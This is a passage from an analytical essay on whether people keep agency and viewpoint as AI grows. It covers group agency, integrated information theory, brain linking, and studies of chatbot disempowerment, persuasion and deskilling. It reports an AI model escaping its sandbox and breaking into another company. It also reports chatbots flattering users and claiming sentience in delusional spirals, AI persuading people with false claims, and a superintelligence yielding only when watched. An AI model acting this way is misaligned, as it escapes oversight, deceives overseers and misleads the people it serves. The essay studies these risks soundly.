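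Gradual change so far is also poor evidence that change will stay gradual, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues. Narayanan says that the framework holds unless there is a break, for instance if AI begins to improve itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would be enough, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the machine. Better AI doesn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for years, for example. They also exclude military AI from their analysis and make no predictions about what comes after the period they describe. They mainly discuss how to avoid creating a superintelligence that could absorb human agency, so they say little about what would happen to that agency if somebody created one anyway.

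Even within that period, it isn't obvious how much people would still decide. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes a future in which, on its author's reading of Narayanan, AI takes over most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to next. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, but a chief executive who accepts nearly everything AI proposes is already close to that future.

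Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The Hugging Face attack is recent evidence against this. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that models have become powerful enough for failures in testing to affect real systems, though the damage disclosed so far was limited. The law did little to help. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* notes that the attack wouldn't have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it, and that engineers know how to do both. That may be true, but people's control then depends on companies using these methods even when a rival gains by skipping them.

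Narayanan agrees that keeping control will take policy and political effort. He says that keeping it himself takes about ten hours a week of learning new subjects and ways of working. He also tries to master a task before using AI for it, because otherwise he would lose what little skill he had. The doctor with ninety seconds per patient would need an employer willing to give her time for this kind of learning.

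## Whether a part of a larger agent can keep its own will and viewpoint

The hospital that employs the doctor is already something like a larger agent. It has a policy on frail patients, turns down job applicants and can be sued, and it acts through people who have plans of their own. Whether the doctor keeps her will, or agency, inside it is a separate question from whether she keeps her viewpoint. Philosophers who study groups have mostly worked on the will, and consciousness researchers on the viewpoint.

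### How a group gets a view of its own

Suppose a committee of three doctors can approve an operation only if the patient is likely to survive the anaesthetic and likely to get worse without surgery.

| | Likely to survive the anaesthetic? | Likely to get worse without surgery? | Operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dr Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Dr Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

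A majority of the doctors accepts each condition for operating, but a majority also votes against operating, so the committee is inconsistent even though each doctor is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts, where the reverse can also happen. In an example that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore want a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground.

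The committee can restore consistency by voting only on the conditions and accepting whatever follows. It will then operate, although two of its three members oppose the operation. If there were a third condition and each doctor doubted a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the committee would approve an operation that all three doctors oppose. According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit's key claim is that some groups face such pressure to be consistent that they adopt views that many or all of their members reject.

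A cleverer voting rule wouldn't help much. In a result that *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises, Christian List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows members any consistent opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way. Letting the conditions decide the conclusion gives up the last requirement. List and Pettit infer that a group that keeps its judgements consistent is an agent in its own right, because nobody can work out its views just by counting its members' votes on each question.

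Some philosophers reply that talk of group agents hides what individuals are doing. Dr Baker thinks the patient would survive the anaesthetic, but he can block the operation by voting as if he didn't, because that condition then fails by two votes to one. An observer who saw only the committee's reasoning would miss this. Whether or not this objection refutes group agency, the example shows that Baker still has his own will. He has an aim the committee doesn't share and can act on it through his vote. The committee also can't perform the operation itself, so a surgeon still has to decide whether to do what it says.

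Members of a group remain agents as long as they have their own aims and either some say in its decisions or a way to leave. Losing a vote doesn't end their agency, but a member's say can become too small to matter. If everyone else votes by tossing a coin, one person's vote decides the result half the time in a committee of three, about 2.5% of the time in an assembly of 1,001, and about once in 40,000 votes in a group of a billion. Large democracies make up for this with parties, courts and newspapers, and by letting people leave. Nobody could leave a singleton that governs the whole world, so its members would have to rely on their say in its decisions.

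They may also have less room to act than members of human organisations. Head offices leave many decisions to local staff partly because they can't absorb everything those staff know. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that limited communication forces human organisations into deep hierarchies, whereas AI could gather information and plan for a large collective more centrally. It also expects AI agents to form group agents, such as fully automated companies, whose aims differ from those of the agents inside them. If head office no longer needs the doctor to make decisions locally, she will keep her discretion only if head office wants her to.

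### Agents made of agents

A crowd in a shopping centre is not an agent, but a company arguably is. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit admits that he can't satisfactorily explain the difference, so he uses the practical test of whether treating the collective as an agent helps to predict its behaviour. The test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win.

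*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) measures how well a group's behavior can be predicted by treating the group as one agent. The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world's total, and each country sets its level by a vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They compared their errors with those of a forecast that nothing would change. Treating countries as agents cut the error by 88.6% when the median voter decided, and by 95% under a scheme that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. It raised the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen dictated the policy.

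When the researchers changed what citizens wanted, even the simulated countries that behaved most like single agents changed what they did. A group can therefore be a coherent agent while its members still influence it. But this is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, including that a country's preferences have the same mathematical form as a citizen's. The simulated countries also could not influence their citizens' preferences.

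Kulveit mentions a company that wants more loyal employees because loyalty serves its other goals. He wants a mathematical theory that can describe such conflicts between a larger agent and its parts, including cases where the larger agent gains agency at its members' expense. The theory should represent beliefs and goals, and treat departments, companies and states as the same kind of object. Game theory fails this requirement because it treats players and coalitions as different things. He also hopes for a definition of kindness, meaning a way for the whole to treat its parts well instead of suppressing them. One of his readers objected that even a single human mind is poorly described as a set of agents, and that computer scientists like the idea more than neuroscientists do.

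Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees that existing theories describe merging agents badly. In the standard theory, as in Tarsney's proofs, an agent maximises its expected utility. When two such agents merge, the new agent's utility is a weighted average of theirs:

*U* = *w* *U*(Ann) + (1 − *w*) *U*(Ben).

Suppose Ann and Ben each care only about how much cake they get, and each slice is worth as much as the last. The merged agent gives every slice to Ann if *w* is above one half and to Ben if it is below. At exactly one half it doesn't care who gets them, so the smallest bribe would decide. Nothing in the merged agent protects Ben's interests as his own. Ngo would rather have them agree on a procedure in which neither gains by cheating, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. He calls an agent organised this way coalitional, and suggests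 that its parts could use markets to make predictions, auctions to choose plans and votes to decide on values.

Defenders of the standard theory answer that Ann and Ben, as described, should be happy with a gamble that gives each an even chance of all the cake. That is correct, because they value an even chance of ten slices the same as five for certain. Ngo replies that the loser has every reason to break the deal afterwards, and that both had reasons to lie about their preferences beforehand. His worry is therefore strongest for parts that still have a will, because if merging had really removed Ben's separate aims, nobody would be left to break the agreement.

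Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when joining benefits every part. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and assume that it favours the outcomes it makes likely. To combine two agents with equal weight, one multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each agent then scores the combination by the average of log *P*ᵢ(*o*), where *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability it gave to outcome *o* by itself. The agent gains from joining if

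Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) > Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*),

where *P* is the combined set of probabilities.

Suppose that Ann, left to herself, would spend 80% of her evenings at the cinema, 19% in a bar and 1% at home, while Ben would spend 80% at the cinema, 1% in a bar and 19% at home. Together they go to the cinema about 90% of the time and split the rest evenly between the bar and home. Both their scores rise from −0.54 to −0.51. Agents can't all gain like this when there are only two possible outcomes, or when a randomly chosen agent decides each time. Some sets of agents can't combine to everyone's benefit whatever weight each one gets.

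Lee and colleagues also proved that an agent can gain from joining a larger one while one of its own parts loses. A hospital, for example, might benefit from joining a national network while its doctors end up worse off. The comparison is loose, because the scores come from the way engineers train neural networks and don't measure human welfare. They don't measure will either, so Ann's score would be the same whether she chose the arrangement or woke up in it, and whether or not she could leave. Nobody has yet produced the method Kulveit asked for to calculate how much agency the whole has taken from its parts.

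### Whether one mind can contain another

A person can lose an argument with a committee and still be a separate observer. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since the early 2000s, gives a definite account of when she would stop being one. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start from features that they think every experience must have, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. For example, they think an experience is a single whole with definite borders. Somebody looking at a bedroom sees the left and right sides together, and doesn't see the wall behind her head.

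Their answer depends on φ (phi), which roughly measures how much of a system's power to affect itself would be lost if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. Two people on the telephone form a system with a very low φ, because cutting the line changes almost nothing in either person's head. Under the exclusion rule, when systems share parts, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* states, for an earlier version of the theory, that conscious systems can't overlap, so an element can belong to only one at a time.

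Suppose engineers join Ann's brain to Ben's and, for simplicity, that the link leaves the φ of each separate brain unchanged. The numbers below are invented.

| Link | φ of Ann's brain | φ of Ben's brain | φ of both together | Conscious minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 10 | 2 | Ann and Ben |
| Strong | 10 | 10 | 14 | One joint mind |

With the weak link, Ann and Ben can exchange signals but remain two observers, and no third mind forms. With the strong link, only the joint system is conscious, and Ann's and Ben's separate minds no longer exist. The change is sudden, with two observers at a joint value of 9.9 and one at 10.1.

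If the theory is right, people who are connected only by phones and screens would keep their viewpoints, even if a larger system controlled them completely. The system itself might not have a viewpoint. Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that ordinary digital computers integrate so little information, as the theory defines it, that they wouldn't be conscious even if they simulated a brain perfectly. A superintelligence on such hardware could use people as parts while they remained the only observers in it. Different hardware, or a dense enough link to living brains, could change that.

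Nobody can check this by calculating φ for a brain, because that would require comparing every possible set of the brain's elements. A network of just 300 elements has more than 10⁹⁰ such sets.

The exclusion rule also has critics who accept much of the rest of the theory. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* questions whether the rule follows from the claim that experiences have definite borders. Two overlapping circles each have a definite edge, so it isn't obvious why two overlapping systems couldn't each have a definite experience. The rule is still well motivated, because without it a brain would be conscious, and perhaps so would the same brain minus any one of its 86 billion neurons, which would put billions of nearly identical observers in every head.

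Other philosophers think that minds can be nested. Ned Block imagined tiny intelligent beings whose spaceships behave exactly like the particles that make up ordinary matter. A traveller settles in their part of the universe and eats the local food until all the matter in her brain consists of their ships. She behaves as she always did, and it would be strange if either she or the beings in the ships had stopped being conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel uses cases like this to argue that a materialist should take seriously the idea that the United States is conscious, since it too processes information, responds to its surroundings and represents itself. If he is right, a superintelligence with people as its parts could have a viewpoint while they kept theirs.

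These arguments rely on intuitions about creatures nobody has met. But the exclusion rule also has the odd implication that slightly strengthening a cable could end Ann's experience while she went on talking about it.

### Testing the theory

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of integrated information theory, though it didn't involve joined brains. The study compared the theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central role. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters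 and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, measured the magnetic fields produced by the brains of another 102, and recorded the brain activity of 34 patients through electrodes already inside their skulls.

Integrated information theory predicted that the back of the brain would hold the content of an experience for as long as it lasted. Using recordings from electrodes there, researchers could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture was on the screen, and adding data from the front of the brain didn't improve the results. But information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, and activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long a picture stayed up. The theory also predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised throughout the experience,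 but they synchronised only briefly, which Ferrante and colleagues regard as a substantial challenge to the theory.

The rival theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 electrodes there showed this pattern. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction held up fully and that the researchers declined to name a winner. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have since described how they will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

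The 2025 results lower confidence in integrated information theory's account of the brain but provide little evidence for or against exclusion, its rule about overlapping minds. Ferrante and colleagues tested where brain activity occurs and how long it lasts, because the mathematical core of either theory they compared is hard to test directly. Tononi could change his mind about which brain areas matter and still keep this rule.

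### Brains that surgeons divided and brains that nature joined

Split-brain surgery is the closest thing to a merger in reverse. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves. Starting in the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients who had had this surgery by flashing pictures to the left or right of where they were looking. The right half of the brain receives what appears on the left, but the left half usually controls speech. A patient shown a spoon on the left would often say she had seen nothing, then pick out a spoon with her left hand.

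Many researchers concluded that the operation had produced two observers in one skull. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this after studying two patients at length. Wherever something appeared in view, both patients could report its presence and rough location, by speaking or with either hand. But they couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched a shape on the right. Pinto and colleagues inferred that the patients had divided perception but a single consciousness. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that the two halves of the brain might be using the remaining nerve pathways, or cueing each other through small movements of the body. Two patients are too few to settle the question. Even in a much larger study, researchers would have to infer the number of observers from what patients can report and compare.

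Outside the laboratory, a split-brain patient mostly behaves like one person. The two hemispheres share a body, a history and most of their aims, so they seldom have reason to disagree. They can apparently share one will even if each has its own viewpoint.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, seem to be the opposite case. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami, the structures that relay most signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that one girl can respond to what the other sees or feels. Susan Dominus, who visited them for *The New York Times Magazine*, heard that Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't, and that Tatiana tries to scrape the taste off her own tongue while Krista eats it. The twins have different temperaments and quarrel, and Dominus heard each of them say "I" but never "we".

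If the reports about the twins are accurate, two people can share some sensations and still have separate wills. That counts against the idea that any direct link between brains would start to merge two people into one. But there is only one such pair, and most of the public evidence consists of observations by relatives, doctors and reporters. The twins' brains also grew up connected, so their case can't show what would happen if two adults connected their brains.

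Experiments on adults have used far weaker links. In 2014 Rajesh Rao and colleagues paired a sender who could see a computer game with a receiver who couldn't. When the sender imagined moving a hand, a computer detected the change in brain activity and triggered a magnetic pulse over the receiver's motor cortex, which made the receiver's hand press the fire button. Accuracy in the three pairs ranged from 25% to 83%. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two senders each told a receiver whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. To signal yes, a magnetic pulse made the receiver see a flash of light. Five groups of three made the right move 81.25% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers corrupted one sender's signals, receivers learned to trust the other sender more.

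The participants' wills stayed largely separate. BrainNet's receivers could weigh the advice and ignore it, as they could a text message. Rao's receivers had less control, since the pulse moved their hands whether or not they had decided to move them. Neither experiment came close to joining two viewpoints. A sender in BrainNet sent one yes or no at a time, while the corpus callosum has 200 million fibres that can each fire many times a second.

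In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola consider what a link on that scale might do. They describe an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would work with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. If two people connected their exocortices, they might simply communicate better, or they might become one mind, like a split-brain operation in reverse. People might also copy and share memories without merging permanently. Sotala and Valpola think the borders of personal identity could loosen over time, or even become unnecessary.

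The proposal is most plausible for two human brains, because each would be learning to use signals from something much like itself. Even then, the adult cortex would have to be flexible enough to do that, which nobody has shown on anything like this scale. The two halves of a brain contribute about equally to its thinking, but a person merged with a superintelligence might supply a millionth of the joint system's. Some of her memories might survive, as a few of a baby's habits survive in the adult, without anyone remaining who thought as she did.

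### What would settle it

Researchers could test whether a part has kept its will without first solving the problem of consciousness. They would change what the part wants and see whether anything else changes, as Jørgensen and colleagues did with their simulated citizens. They would also have to check whether the larger agent had produced those wants, and what happened to parts that tried to leave. The test would be much harder to run on a superintelligence that knew about it, because it could yield to the part's wants only when people were watching.

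A useful first test for viewpoints would be to give linked brains the task that Pinto's patients failed. Each Hogan twin would see a shape, and either twin would try to say whether the two matched, without speaking or signalling to each other. Success would show that the link carries enough detail for a comparison, but not how many observers made it. Engineers might one day be able to strengthen a link between two volunteers gradually and then switch it off. Integrated information theory predicts that two experiences would suddenly become one, while views that allow nested minds don't predict this sudden change. But both brains might store memories of the joint period, and afterwards Ann and Ben would each say "I was there", whichever theory was true. Counting the observers would require a theory of consciousness that had already proved reliable in easier cases, and the 2025 test showed that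 the leading candidates haven't.

A person's will depends on what her choices do, and her viewpoint depends on whether she experiences the world, so she could lose either one first. If the larger agent overrode the doctor's choices, or she gradually lost her agency, she would still have her viewpoint. In a merger, her viewpoint could end while her aims went on to govern something far more powerful than she was. She might accept that if she cares only that frail patients get home, but if she also wants to be there when they do, she would lose something she wanted even if every patient recovered.

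## Whether people are already giving up agency to AI systems

A doctor can ask a chatbot about a frail patient without losing agency, and if she learns something true about the anaesthetic, she can choose better. She loses some agency if she stops weighing the risks herself, or signs an order that doesn't fit what she and the patient care about. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, which has let researchers look for such losses by testing how chatbots respond, analysing real conversations and running experiments on users. These studies can show how readily people give way to systems much weaker than a superintelligence, which matters for gradual loss of agency, but not what a superintelligence would do with that readiness.

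### How chatbots treat their users' choices

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. Language models also did most of the testing. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated how well each one suited the test. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and took one from each. Another OpenAI model, o3, then marked the answers, starting each at 10 points and deducting points for any listed faults.

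In one test, a statistics student wants help working out why a measure of her model's accuracy keeps falling as she adds variables, without being told the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that she add random variables and watch what happened, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0, because the deductions for its faults totaled 18 points.

| Behaviour | Average score | Range of results |
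|---|---|---|
| Asks when a request leaves out something crucial | 24.2% | Four of the newest models scored 62–81%, twelve older ones under 10% |
| Respects unusual values | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Corrects false claims | 39.6% | xAI highest at 50.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Helps users learn | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus highest at 62.0% |
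| Declines to act as a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values. In the tests of unusual values, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and a model loses points for steering her back towards money. Newer models didn't always do better. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining close relationships, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

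Helpfulness and support for agency can conflict. A user who asks whether to quit her job and says she is too stressed to decide wants a recommendation. The typical model hesitated and then gave one, which followed her instructions but lowered its score for supporting agency. An experienced user may also leave out details on purpose and prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

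People also disagree about which answers support agency. When 468 people marked 900 of the answers, o3's marks agreed moderately with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the typical person's marks agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). A larger limitation is that each test is a single invented message in English. The scores measure how models behave, not whether people give up agency, since someone can ignore a chatbot that tells her to quit her job.

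### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, covers 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, if her value judgements aren't really her own, or if her actions don't fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy before wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

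Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. The most common kind of severe potential was for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

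The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm and found users acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a message the next day may never tell the chatbot. They could also be lower, because a model that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if no one had been harmed. Claude's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that isn't precise enough to rule out such a small error rate.

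To look for a trend, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed, and signs of actual harm became less common again towards the end of the period.

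Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. They also rated conversations highly when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but gave low ratings when they had acted against their values. This makes sense because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, but people usually don't realise that they have come to believe something false. Training chatbots directly on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that misleads users.

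In a further test, the researchers checked whether Anthropic's usual training method encourages disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a model into such replies, then used one of the company's preference models, which score replies during training, to choose among up to 32 replies to each conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't raise or lower the share of disempowering ones much.

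In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had already come to harm and whose delusions had grown during long exchanges with chatbots. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that their chatbot was conscious. The researchers had a language model label the messages, and its labels matched the majority human judgement about 78% of the time in a sample of 560.

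More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or uncritical agreement, and 37.5% described the user or their ideas as hugely important. In 21.2%, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Chatbots sometimes encouraged violent thoughts, though the article gives conflicting rates of 17% and a third.

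A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, so these users had lost the ability to weigh reasons properly on the subject of their delusions. But the study can't show how often this happens, because it included only people who reported harm, and it excluded chat logs without signs of delusion. It also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, because someone who is becoming ill may both talk to a chatbot for longer and steer it towards strange ideas.

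### How AI changes people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far of AI's power to persuade. The preprint, which first appeared in June and was later extended, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

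The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

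The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Today's AI therefore seems to get its advantage from making more claims, without needing special insight into how people think. A superintelligence might have that insight as well as the ability to make more claims. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

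In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI by 21.3p. But when the researchers contacted people from the opinion experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

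Persuasion alone isn't a loss of agency, because someone who changes her mind after a well-informed friend gives her facts is still choosing for reasons. Of the people who opposed a position before talking to the AI, 48% ended up supporting it, so about half were not persuaded. The results for false claims are more worrying, because people changed their minds for reasons they would probably reject if they knew the facts. All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers, and the participants were paid, so a doctor's colleagues might still persuade her better than an AI could.

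Writing assistants can influence people without openly arguing with them. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to argue for that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a larger study in 2026 that tested the same idea with 2,582 people and topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote.

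People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice its bias or its influence. Warnings about the bias didn't reduce the effect, whether people read them before or after writing, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Live suggestions also influenced people more than similar text on a page. The writing process may partly explain this. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions, found that people working with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their own memory for ideas and began judging and developing the AI's.

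Many people also let AI speak for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political issues as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. An AI turned each response into a paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their view. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, usually slightly. Participants who had written a full paragraph may have accepted the AI's version because it kept their argument. But those who gave only a rating and accepted the result let the AI invent their reasons, which is a mild form of substitution.

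However, people often keep their own judgement when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed.

### Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike

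Good advice can leave each person better off while reducing the number of ideas in a group. Suppose ten people in a town plan fundraising events separately and think of seven different kinds. A chatbot then suggests a quiz night to all ten, and they all follow the suggestion. Each event may raise more money than its organiser's original idea would have, but the town now has one kind of event instead of seven.

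*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. That comparison is weak evidence about students who use AI for help, because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone.

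How much AI reduces the variety of people's ideas appears to depend heavily on how they use it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. When the AI supplied the ideas, the metaphors became more alike across the group, although readers generally rated the individual metaphors more highly. When people supplied the ideas and the AI only refined them, the metaphors stayed varied across the group. Non-native speakers who came up with ideas in their first language produced the most varied metaphors.

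A writer who freely picks the AI's idea still has her agency, even if thousands of others pick the same one. But the group would have fewer alternatives to choose from later. That could become a loss of agency if a few companies' models supplied most of a society's ideas, because people can't choose an option that nobody has thought of. These studies measure stories, essays and metaphors over short periods, so they are far from showing that this has happened.

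### Whether people lose skills they stop using

In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors began using AI to spot growths in some patients. In these examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after. This fits the fear that doctors who use AI will get out of practice. But the researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use AI, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop.

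Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice work correctly, but then did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A second chatbot, designed to give hints rather than answers, improved practice results even more and largely avoided the later harm. The first group failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had. Still, the second group's results are encouraging because they suggest that a change in design can prevent much of the harm.

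Losing a skill doesn't always reduce agency. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still go where she likes. The doctor's case is different, because she needs her skill to judge whether the AI's draft is right.

### When influence becomes a loss of agency

Almost everything people read or hear influences them, so a study that finds a change in opinion or behaviour doesn't by itself show a loss of agency. It helps to ask whether the person would still accept her choice if she understood how the AI had shaped it, and whether she could realistically have chosen otherwise.

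The people who sent a message and then said it wasn't them suffered a real but usually small loss. The people with delusions suffered a much greater one if the chatbots helped to cause it. The doctors in Poland may have lost some of their ability to do the work without AI.

The writing assistants are harder to judge. Most writers didn't know that the assistant had influenced them, which suggests a loss of agency, but warnings didn't reduce the influence. Perhaps the warned writers couldn't resist the suggestions, or they found them convincing. People also absorb opinions from newspapers and friends without noticing. To compare these fairly, we would need to know whether an AI's unnoticed influence is stronger, or harder to escape because the same few systems reach everyone.

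Ordinary delegation passes both parts of the test. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint, reads it and sends it has saved an hour and still made the choice. Users' high ratings of disempowering conversations don't show that those users lost agency, since people may knowingly prefer to leave some decisions to others.

### What would have to hold over years

The gradual loss of agency that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires effects that last, spread through institutions and become hard to reverse. The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. If every conversation permanently shifted someone's opinion by 1.9 points and the shifts added up, one conversation a month could move it by about 23 points in a year. If each conversation only restored what had faded since the last one, the lasting shift would stay near 1.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing repeated conversations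 for this reason.

A single conversation is also too short to show dependence. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years to see whether they ask AI about more of their decisions and whether they can stop when they want to. For skills, it matters most whether junior doctors still learn to work without AI.

There is even less evidence about whole institutions. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI systems compete by themselves. If those teams are cheaper but express their members' values less faithfully, competition could spread the problem even though every team includes people. The study doesn't test this. A test would need to show that such teams win business, that they make choices their members wouldn't endorse, and that firms would fail if they tried to go back to people working alone, like the grocery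 wholesaler in the earlier example.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, some behaviours that support users' agency declined sharply between generations of Claude, but the newest models asked clarifying questions much more often. These results weaken any claim that AI support for human agency can only decline. Companies can evidently change these behaviours within a year or two, though they may not want to if users prefer a chatbot that decides for them.

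### A study that could decide it

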